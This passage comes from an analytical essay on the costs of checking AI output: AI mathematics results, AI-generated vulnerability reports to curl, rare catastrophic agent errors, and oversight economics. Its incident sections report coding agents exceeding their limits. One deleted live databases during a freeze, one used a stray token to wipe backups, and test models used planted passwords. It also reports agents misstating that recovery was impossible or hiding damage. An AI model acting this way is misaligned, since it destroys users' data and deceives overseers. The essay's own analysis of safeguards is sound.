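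The two approaches do clearly differ in how the experts' workload grows. If Feng and colleagues had run their agent on 7,000 similar problems, experts would have had about 2,120 candidates to judge. With Lean, experts review each statement once and then look only at the proofs that pass, so failed attempts add no work for them. Formal checking therefore becomes more attractive as success gets rarer, provided that computing is cheap and somebody can state the problem in Lean.

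### Successes without a count of failures

Most news about AI and mathematics leaves out the information needed to calculate the cost of each success. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the number of attempts, nobody can work out a success rate. Tao also complained that companies often leave out the cost of computing and the amount of human help, and that it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

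GPT-6 Astra's 14 successful attempts in FrontierMath Erdős cost an average of $326, but the search cost at least $44,000 per resolved conjecture, more than 130 times as much. A company that published only the successful attempts could have truthfully reported the $326 average, but that figure would have been misleading.

OpenAI said the tokens that found the solutions for its ten results in August cost about $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. If failures cost as much as successes, the true cost would be ten times higher if the model had solved one problem in ten, and a hundred times higher if it had solved one in a hundred.

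The research literature has the same gap. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) collected 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 and found 1,712 whose authors said that AI had contributed to the research itself. These papers discussed 717 named open problems, and their authors described 71% of the problems as fully resolved. An AI system classified the problems from the authors' descriptions, without checking any mathematics. Even if every claim is correct, 71% isn't a success rate, because mathematicians who try an AI model on an open problem and make no progress seldom write a paper about it. When researchers fixed the list of problems in advance, the success rates were 2% for Feng and colleagues (13 of 700) and 3% for the best model in FrontierMath Erdős.

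On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published its largest release, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that each result used an average of about three hours of computing at the level of the ChatGPT Pro service, and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a figure OpenAI provided. Counting each family as one success, the success rate was about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, presumably for a different set of problems.

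Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of such computing costs between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each family of results cost between $1,100 and $10,800. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, which would each cost between $1,700 and $17,000. The upper end is close to the price in FrontierMath Erdős, but many of these results are much more important than a typical Erdős problem. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of them as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

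### Who checked the results of 2026?

The easiest results to check were those that consisted of a single object. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that a certain kind of polynomial map never sends two points to the same place. A single map of that kind that does so refutes it, and a computer can check the example with ordinary algebra. According to Liu, others verified the counterexample within a day in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. Liu adds that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open.

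Few problems have answers of this kind. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof was an argument in English that drew on algebraic number theory. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company privately asked leading mathematicians to check it. Such experts cost more than a computer, but the nine who verified the argument also wrote an explanation of it, and one of them, Will Sawin, improved on the construction.

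The largest results are too long for anyone to read every line. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 34,000 hours to read it, or 17 years of full-time work. To trust the result, a reader needs to examine only the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms, and a computer can check the rest. But a short note can't give mathematicians much help in understanding why the hypothesis is true.

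People can still disagree about what a Lean proof establishes, because computer checking can't settle whether the formal statement matches the informal problem. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof has about 230,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes this as resolving the Millennium Prize problem on the equations. Liu distinguishes the result from the prize problem without a force, and reports a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

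The October release had all these difficulties. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of 719 manuscripts (42%) had Lean proofs of their main results. Leech and colleagues report that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned that some of the other results might have problems and promised to fix them quickly. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also commits the company to better citations and explanations in future releases, which readers need to judge whether a result is new.

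OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two depended on it. Within days the company had also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum error rate because few of the manuscripts can have had a careful reader by then. Leech and colleagues note that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, and a proof with a gap may still be worth a great deal if somebody can close it.

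AI may also take over some of this reading. Liu describes OSVerify, a checking system in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. Using GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's preprints that the company's own model had overlooked. Liu, who works on such systems, presents these as case studies, so they do not show the error rate for the whole release or the share of errors that OSVerify misses.

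The remaining 419 manuscripts need a reader or a formal proof before other mathematicians can safely build on them. If a specialist spent 20 hours on each one at $100 an hour, the reading would cost $2,000 a manuscript, or about $840,000 in total. The $2,000 is at least twice Leech and colleagues' estimate of the computing cost per result.

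## What happens when one party generates and another has to check?

When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, it got the attention and left much of the reading to other people. Maintainers of free software have faced the same division of work for longer. The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Outsiders send the project reports of *vulnerabilities*, bugs that an attacker could exploit, and a small security team has to find out which are real.

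### Why the sender keeps sending

Suppose a report has a chance p of being genuine. The sender spends s on producing it and earns a reward r if it is genuine. The receiver spends k on checking it and gains W from a genuine report, before paying the reward. On average they gain:

- sender: pr − s
- receiver: p(W − r) − k
- both together: pW − k − s

The reward cancels in the last line because one side pays it to the other. A sender who cares only about the first line ignores k, however large it is.

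curl used to pay $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Stenberg (2025), curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four people, for anything from 30 minutes to three hours each. If they spend an hour each and their time costs $100 an hour, k is about $350. Assume also that a genuine report is worth $3,000 to curl and that an AI-written one costs the sender $2. With a $500 reward, the average gains per report are:

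| Chance that the report is genuine | Sender | Receiver | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | $81 | $67 | $148 |
| 1 in 20 | $23 | −$225 | −$202 |
| 1 in 250 | $0 | −$340 | −$340 |

The sender and receiver together lose money when a submission's chance of identifying a genuine flaw is below about 12%, but the sender profits down to 0.4%. At 0.4%, the receiver would have to spend $87,500 on checking, on average, to find one genuine flaw.

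The effort of writing a report used to discourage people from sending ones that were unlikely to succeed. If each report cost the sender $60 in time, the sender would need a 12% chance of success to break even, close to the 14% that the two sides would need together. AI removed most of the sender's cost without reducing the receiver's cost of checking.

### From one in six to one in twenty, and back

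By July 2025, curl had paid a little over $90,000 in bounties over six years for reports of 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. About one report in six used to be genuine, according to Brockmeier's account of a talk by Stenberg. The share fell to about 5% in the first half of 2025, and by early 2026 Stenberg put it at one in 20 or 30. A report from May 2025 described an attack on curl and included debugger output, but the output was fake and the supposedly faulty function didn't exist.

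At $350 a report, checking costs $2,100 for each genuine vulnerability if one report in six is genuine, and $8,750 if one in 25 is. Checking had come to cost more than the bounty.

The curl team stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a website that handles them for many organisations, to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake. curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying bounties.

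The reports then improved sharply. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the team was confirming 15–16% of reports, a share at least as high as in 2024, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost every reporter used AI, but invented flaws were no longer a problem.

Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who were gambling on a payout, but it can't explain the whole change. Better models are a more likely cause, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

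### Why better reports made more work

The team can close an invented report as soon as one of its claims fails, but a plausible one takes much longer. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) lists the steps: verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss all this with the reporter and the rest of the team. By May, more than one report a day was arriving. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says each report takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer.

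Suppose the team needs four hours of combined work to dismiss a report and 20 to deal with a confirmed one. If the number of reports doubles and the share confirmed rises from 5% to 15.5%, the work changes like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 5 | 31 |
| Total hours | 480 | 1,296 |
| Hours per confirmed vulnerability | 96 | 42 |

Each vulnerability now takes less than half as many hours to find, but the team needs 2.7 times as many hours in total. A company that made money from each one could hire more people. curl is free, and most of the benefit goes to users who pay nothing, so finding more vulnerabilities per hour doesn't give the team more time to work.

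The team also cannot skip the minor flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the team considered dismissing all low-severity flaws. But the CVE programme, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has an appeals process. If curl refuses an entry for a real vulnerability, someone else will issue one.

### One email, 45 vulnerabilities

curl rates vulnerabilities LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. In May, Stenberg wrote that the most recent HIGH one dated from October 2023. Then, on September 15, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported another, found with a new scanning tool. As Stenberg (2026) explains in *A UAF turned RCE*, a malicious server could make curl run the attacker's code during an upload. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out. An attack would require so many conditions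 that a crash was the likelier result, but this was still one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* that the find persuaded curl to join the scanning service. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, enrolled projects receive findings straight from the model, without the human review that Anthropic otherwise carries out. Enrolment therefore moves the checking from Anthropic to the project, with the project's consent. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. Anthropic has its own backlog. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

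On November 5, curl received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and the rest LOW. Stenberg (2026) gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated LOW | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, the scanner flagged correct code in curl, and the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

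The scan's success rate depends on what counts as a win. It was 11% for confirmed vulnerabilities, which is below curl's average for 2026, and 91% for any real problem in the code. The scan found no HIGH flaws. The 11% also depends on curl's criteria, because the team had recently raised its requirements for LOW and might have confirmed more of the same findings in the spring.

Checking the batch at $350 a finding would cost $15,750. If the five vulnerabilities are worth $3,000 each, the batch pays for itself as long as the average ordinary bug is worth more than about $21. If each vulnerability is worth only the $500 that curl used to pay for a minor one, the average ordinary bug has to be worth about $370. Neither figure includes the cost of repairs. Stenberg doubts that many of the bugs matter much, since no user seems to have run into them. Two weeks later, 11 were still waiting for a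 fix.

Another AI-assisted search produced few confirmed vulnerabilities. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. A week later, the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*).

Stenberg wrote in November that curl might reconsider taking part if the scanner's findings stayed this trivial. When wins are rare, one batch without a HIGH flaw is weak evidence that the next will have none. But the scanner also rates its findings, and Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem. If that holds for AI models too, a batch rated LOW is very unlikely to contain a HIGH flaw, so the team can wait to check it until they have time. Stenberg (2026) reports in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* that they did this in December, when 25 more LOW findings arrived just before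 a release.

### Receivers with more money

Organisations with paid security staff face the same imbalance between generating and checking. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, the engineering time for review came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. But a company that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the review, so it has a reason to limit the scan or filter the results first.

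The same slides list 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in spring 2026 and 127 in Chrome, up from 30. Mozilla and Google, which make these browsers, employ engineers to do this work. The figures leave out reports that didn't lead to a fix, so they can't be compared with curl's 15–16%. But they suggest that a well-staffed organization can fix a large number of vulnerabilities when it receives many reports.

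### What has worked

Removing the reward should have stopped anyone who sent reports only for money. The volume rose anyway, so many senders must have had other motives. Some want credit for a published vulnerability, and Stenberg thinks many believe they are helping. At the same talk, an audience member whose project had never offered a bounty described a 600% increase in reports.

When curl asked reporters to declare their use of AI, three or four did so before people stopped admitting it. Bans and lower reputation scores on HackerOne did little, because a reporter can open a new account the next day, but public shaming helped somewhat.

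A deposit would make the sender bear part of the cost of a bad report. In the example above, a deposit of about $64, refunded for genuine reports, would stop senders from profiting once the chance of success fell below 12%. A reader of Brockmeier's article instead proposed charging $10 and paying back $20 for a genuine report, but senders motivated by money would then need to be more than 50% sure, and curl would lose many reports worth checking. Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. The $64 deposit also wouldn't have helped much in 2026, since senders whose reports are genuine 15% of the time would still profit.

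curl has also limited what it accepts. It took no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, under terms that Stenberg (2026) set out in *curl summer of bliss*. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to neglected work, and no emergency arose. No company bought a support contract to get its reports handled, which Stenberg takes as a sign that commercial users weren't worried. It was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. A pause also postpones much of the work instead of removing it, and in October about 10 reports a day arrived for several days, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That month, curl also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time.

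Requiring a *reproducer*, a small program or set of steps that triggers the problem, would once have filtered out most careless senders. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that making one now takes a prompt or two. A reproducer still lowers k because the team can run it to see whether the problem is real, but it doesn't show whether the problem is a vulnerability. Anthropic's 45 findings came with reproducers, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Many also came with patches, but in most cases people still had to write the fix.

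The most successful arrangement may be with Aisle, a security company whose staff share the work. *A curl audit by Aisle*, by Stenberg (2026), credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and its employees have written several dozen changes to the code. Aisle also separately reported 160 ordinary bugs to curl, labelled as such and often with patches. Stenberg (2026) writes in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026* that the team fixes the ones it wants, in any order and with no deadline. Anthropic's scanner labelled 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, so the team had to assess each one as a possible security problem.

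Since October 26, curl has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below HIGH. Stenberg expects this to spread the work on each report among more people, not to reduce it, and accepts that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly earlier. In *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) reports that many newcomers were offering fixes and that reclassifying a report as an ordinary bug had become much easier. But some of the work had shifted from assessing reports to reviewing the newcomers' changes, which was taking more of Stenberg's time.

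### Do security reports still deserve special treatment?

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues that maintainers no longer owe an answer to outsiders who report security flaws. Maintainers are free to ignore most suggestions from strangers, but by custom they have treated security reports differently. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) traces this custom to reporters offering a rare insight and keeping the flaw secret until a fix was ready. AI has made both less valuable. Maintainers can run a model themselves and get about the same mix of real and false findings as in their inbox, and attackers can run one too, so secrecy protects users less. The scarce resource is now the time to work out which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that.

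A maintainer who both runs the scan and checks the findings has no reason to generate findings that aren't worth checking, and can stop scanning when the queue is full. This favours having the receiver run the tools.

Some people want curl to ignore AI-generated reports. Stenberg replies that this would leave users exposed to real flaws, damage curl's reputation, and break commitments to customers who pay for secure releases. His argument supports fixing known vulnerabilities, but a maintainer doesn't know whether a report describes one until someone has checked it. In July, curl itself left reports unread for a month. Valsorda at first thought the pause went too far, but then could not find an argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

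The disagreement is about whether maintainers would find the same flaws themselves. Duplicate reports, which Stenberg says are now common, suggest that people with similar tools often find the same things. But curl was already using several AI tools to analyse its code when Anthropic found the HIGH flaw in September, which is evidence that maintainers would miss some. Valsorda concedes that not everyone can run the best models yet, and expected openly available ones to catch up within one to three months. Until they do, someone with a stronger model can still report flaws that maintainers couldn't have found themselves.

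## Can rare large losses outweigh the wins?

In the batch of 100 outputs above, every escaped error cost $500. Real errors vary in cost as much as wins vary in value. Most waste an hour or an afternoon, but occasionally one deletes a company's database. If a few errors like that account for most of the total loss, the average loss L is as hard to estimate as the average win, and people are likely to underestimate it.

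### Losses that have not happened yet

Suppose an escaped error usually costs $500, but one in 10,000 costs $20 million. The true average is about $2,500. A team that has had 1,000 escaped errors has a 90% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones, in which case its recorded average will be $500. If each check costs $200, the team will then estimate the break-even error rate at 40%, when it is actually 8%. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time will wrongly seem safe to leave unchecked.

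A short record usually misses rare outcomes, so it understates the value of an agent with rare wins and overstates the value of one with rare disasters. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1, errors larger than any of the first 1,000 account for about half of the expected loss on average. At an exponent of 1.5, they account for about 9%.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) calls the true average the "shadow" mean and argues for estimating it from the shape of the tail rather than the average of past losses. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the shadow mean for war casualties was almost three times the sample average when the calculation included smaller wars.

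Random testing has the same weakness. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives a standard formula in which the number of tests needed for a given precision grows with the square of the largest possible loss. If the worst case is ten times as bad, the tester needs a hundred times as many tests, so it makes more sense to search for disasters deliberately. (How many clean results it takes to establish a low error rate is a matter for the next section.)

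Losses have an upper limit, since an agent can't destroy more than it can reach. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) uses a known limit to calculate a finite average from data that seem to have an infinite one. A company can also lower the limit. If losses start at $100 with an exponent of 1.1, the average loss is $1,100. Capping each loss at $10,000 cuts the average to $469, although the cap affects only one error in 160. At an exponent of 1.5, the same cap only lowers the average from $300 to $280.

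### When the average grows and most users lose

Even a correct average can mislead if each loss leaves less to build on. Suppose each run of an agent has a 99% chance of adding 1% to what is at stake and a 1% chance of destroying 80% of it. One run multiplies the mean by

0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.0019,

so the expected value rises by about 0.2% a run.

A single user who keeps going has a different experience. Over a long series, about 99 runs in 100 multiply the stake by 1.01 and the other multiplies it by 0.2. Logarithms turn this long product into a sum, and the average change per run is

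0.99 × ln 1.01 + 0.01 × ln 0.2 = 0.0099 − 0.0161 = −0.0062.

The typical path therefore shrinks by about 0.6% a run. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that when gains and losses multiply, the long-run growth rate converges with probability one to the expected change in the logarithm.

After 500 runs, a $100,000 stake grows to an average of $258,000, but the median user has about $4,400 left. Only 26% of users end with more than they started with. The luckiest 4%, who had one disaster or none, hold 74% of the money. The expected value rises only if the chance of disaster is below 1.23%, and the typical path rises only if it is below 0.61%.

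*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gamble whose expected value grows by 5% a round, while anyone who keeps playing loses about 5% a round. The 5% growth is an average over an infinite group of gamblers, and a single gambler can't draw on the group's winnings.

Sharing gains and losses can bring a project's typical growth closer to the mean. This is why *ergodicity economics*, which studies the gap between the two, includes work on insurance, such as *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024). If three projects each ran the agent above and split the total equally after every run, the typical path would grow by 0.06% a run. With 100 projects, it would grow by about 0.19%, almost the same as the mean. But the disasters have to be independent, and 100 agents that share one password can all fail together.

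So the logarithmic calculation is right when the same assets must cover every loss and produce later gains, or when nobody can replace what was lost. A start-up with one product and one customer database is in that position. Plain expected value is right for many small, independent stakes. Suppose a company worth $10 million risks $1,000 on the same terms, to gain $10 or lose $800. The average gain is $1.90, and the logarithmic calculation lowers it by less than a tenth of a cent.

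### Three cases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, even though Lemkin had given it eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent said that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin got the data back. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demo, and he lost around 100 hours of work.

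Replit had used one database for both testing and live data. It began separating the two automatically and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now gives the agent a read-only copy of live data, and its *Data recovery* describes how a customer can restore the live database to an earlier point in time.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters. Amazon instead blames a role with the wrong permissions, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It also says that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to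 live systems. Whether the agent or the permissions were to blame, narrower permissions would have limited the damage.

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single command, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. According to Railway, which hosted the data and whose account appears in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the data immediately.

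Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it delays the deletion of backups.

In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the data was recovered through something the agent couldn't reach. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) makes this point and adds a third example. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a live database and its automatic backups, and Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal copy. Other victims may not recover their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work.

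### The case against treating every deployment as a risk of ruin

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a user who follows the logarithmic rule strictly must refuse any run with any chance of total loss. The user also couldn't hire an engineer and give them the administrator's password, because that carries some chance of total loss too. The relevant risk is how much the agent adds compared with doing the work some other way. Most tasks also put very little at stake, because a bad draft or an unmerged code change can't bankrupt anyone.

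Severe incidents are easy to find, but nobody knows how often they happen per run. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 public events, some of which are researchers' demonstrations that harmed no customer. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31% of the coding-agent failures it graded, but those failures came from GitHub issues, where people report problems.

Many losses are also temporary. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 31% of the cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were unrecoverable. The 40% includes small losses, such as a day's unsaved work, and may be inflated because people are more likely to report a loss they can't undo.

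Too much caution can also reduce safety. If an agent asks permission for every step, users get tired of answering and approve everything. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let actions go through automatically. Zhong and colleagues think people accept this risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

However, a user can't always tell which tasks are dangerous. The PocketOS agent, for example, was doing a routine job in a test environment. A company's potential loss depends on what the agent can access, whatever the task is.

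### Limiting the loss

A company can limit the damage from any one error without reviewing every output, mainly through backups, restricted permissions, staged release and human approval for irreversible steps.

Backups protect data whatever mistake the agent makes, as long as the agent can't delete them. Kaya and colleagues wrote scripts of typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, and ran them on four database systems. Without preparation, 68 of 80 runs permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each system's makers recommend, none did. The test was easy because the backup was fresh and nobody had done any work since. But it involved no AI model, so the result doesn't depend on how good the agent is.

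**Restricted permissions** can prevent some losses, but agents can still destroy data through the actions they're allowed. Kaya and colleagues also gave small AI models access to live databases, with and without the right to delete whole collections of data. On Valkey, where models often wiped everything with one command, the restriction cut the number of trials that lost original records from 48 of 432 to none. On PostgreSQL, 21 trials lost original records with the restriction and 21 without it, because the models could still delete or change individual rows. Some models that weren't allowed to empty a table deleted rows from it instead. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restrictions, a model used an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in the data, much as the PocketOS agent used the token. Larger models may behave differently, but passwords and tokens shouldn't be where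 any agent can read them.

**Staged release** means giving a change to a few users first. If 1% of users get a faulty update and the company notices before it goes further, the damage is roughly 1% of what a full release would have caused. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a similar safeguard for files, which holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage, such as deleting source files. Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them.

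Asking the user for approval is worth the interruption when a step can't be undone, such as making a payment, emailing customers or exposing a password. YoloFS asks the user before an agent touches sensitive files but lets the agent change project files freely, since the user can undo those changes. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 responses from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were almost the same.

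Backups and staged release help only if someone notices the problem in time. One database system that Kaya and colleagues tested keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes by default. The agent itself may not report the problem. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, Zhong and colleagues found that 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened. Limits on an agent's access also don't help when a person acts on its wrong advice. In one incident on Amazon's shopping site, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, according to Amazon's explanation quoted in Fortune (2026).

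### Limiting the loss compared with checking everything

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a year to a company's systems. Of these, 5% contain an ordinary error that costs $500, and one in 10,000 destroys the live database, which costs $2 million. A check costs $50 a change. Backups and restricted permissions cost $60,000 a year and reduce the cost of a destroyed database to $20,000, except that the backup fails 5% of the time. The average yearly costs are:

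| What the company does | Checks or limits | Ordinary errors | Destroyed databases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $250,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Checks everything and catches half the errors | $500,000 | $125,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,625,000 |
| Checks everything and catches every error | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Limits the loss and checks nothing | $60,000 | $250,000 | $119,000 | $429,000 |

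Limiting the loss costs less than even a perfect check. Without limits, an unchecked change loses $225 on average, so a perfect $50 check is well worth paying for. With limits, the average loss falls to about $37, less than the price of the check, so the company should accept most changes unchecked. It can still review the few that nobody can undo. If there are 100 of those, reviewing them costs $5,000, which pays off if it prevents more than about 4% of the remaining $119,000 loss.

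The result depends on how often the backup fails. If it failed more than about 9% of the time, a perfect check would be cheaper than limiting the loss. Reducing the failure rate by one percentage point saves about $20,000 a year, which would pay for a lot of practice at restoring data. A more realistic check, which catches half the errors, would be cheaper than limiting the loss only if the backup failed more than about two-thirds of the time.

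The result also depends on ordinary errors being cheap, because a backup can't undo what a client has already done with a wrong figure. If ordinary errors cost $1,000 each, an unchecked change would lose about $62 on average even with the limits in place, and a perfect $50 check would also be worth buying.

In about 37% of years, no change destroys the database. A company that doesn't limit its losses then pays $250,000, while one that does pays $310,000 and gets no benefit from the extra $60,000. In about 26% of years, changes destroy the database at least twice, which costs the unprotected company $4 million or more. If it doesn't have that much, the average of $2.25 million isn't a useful guide to what it can afford.

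## Does oversight get cheaper relative to the gains as agents improve?

The company in the last example had an agent whose error rate stayed at 5%. Real agents change every few months. They make fewer errors, complete longer tasks and produce more work for the same money, while the tools for checking that work improve too. Each change affects the balance between gains and oversight costs differently:

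| Change | Effect on the gains | Effect on oversight costs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors become rarer | More outputs are useful | Checks get shorter, slowly at first, and eventually the user can stop checking |
| Tasks get longer | Each success saves more time | Each check usually takes longer too |
| Outputs become more numerous | More chances of a large win | Total checking time grows unless some outputs go unread |
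| Checking tools improve | The user finds more of the wins | Checks get cheaper for work the tools can judge |

Oversight takes less effort relative to the gains when errors are rarer and tools are better. Longer tasks tend to increase both the effort and the gains. More outputs help a user who can choose which ones to read, but they can overwhelm a user who has to read them all.

### Longer tasks

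A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled people take to do the task, not the time the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the horizon. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, uses their typical time as the length of each task, and fits a curve to each model's success rate at different lengths. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

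Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that agents' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

As with the GDPval tasks, if a person redoes every failure by hand, delegation saves time only when the success rate p is greater than k/T, where k is the checking time and T is the time the task takes by hand. At the 50% horizon, checking therefore has to take less than half the task's length. That is equally true of a 1-hour task and a 27-hour one:

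| | 1-hour task | 27-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Longest check that still saves time | 30 minutes | 13.5 hours |
| Average saving if checking takes 27% of the task's length | 14 minutes | 6.2 hours |
| Average loss if checking takes 60% of the task's length | 6 minutes | 2.7 hours |

In GDPval, review took 109 minutes and the task itself took 404, so review took 27% as long as the task. The longer horizon makes the gain 27 times larger, but it also makes the loss 27 times larger if checking is slow.

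Longer tasks improve the balance between gains and oversight if part of the oversight time is fixed. If describing a task takes 10 minutes whatever its length, and checking takes 27% of the task's length, an agent that succeeds on half its tasks loses time on those shorter than about 43 minutes and saves time on longer ones. This advantage may shrink for very large tasks, because their parts can conflict and reviewers tend to do worse on large changes.

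A user can also use a better agent to do short tasks more reliably instead of delegating longer ones. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, it gets a one-hour task right 97.5% of the time. At the 27% checking rate, a person who delegates a single 27-hour task spends an average of 20.8 hours on it, including redoing failures. Splitting the same work into 27 one-hour tasks cuts this to about 8 hours, so splitting is worthwhile if it takes less than about 28 minutes per task. However, METR deliberately uses tasks that are hard to split into independent parts, so this option applies mainly to other kinds of work.

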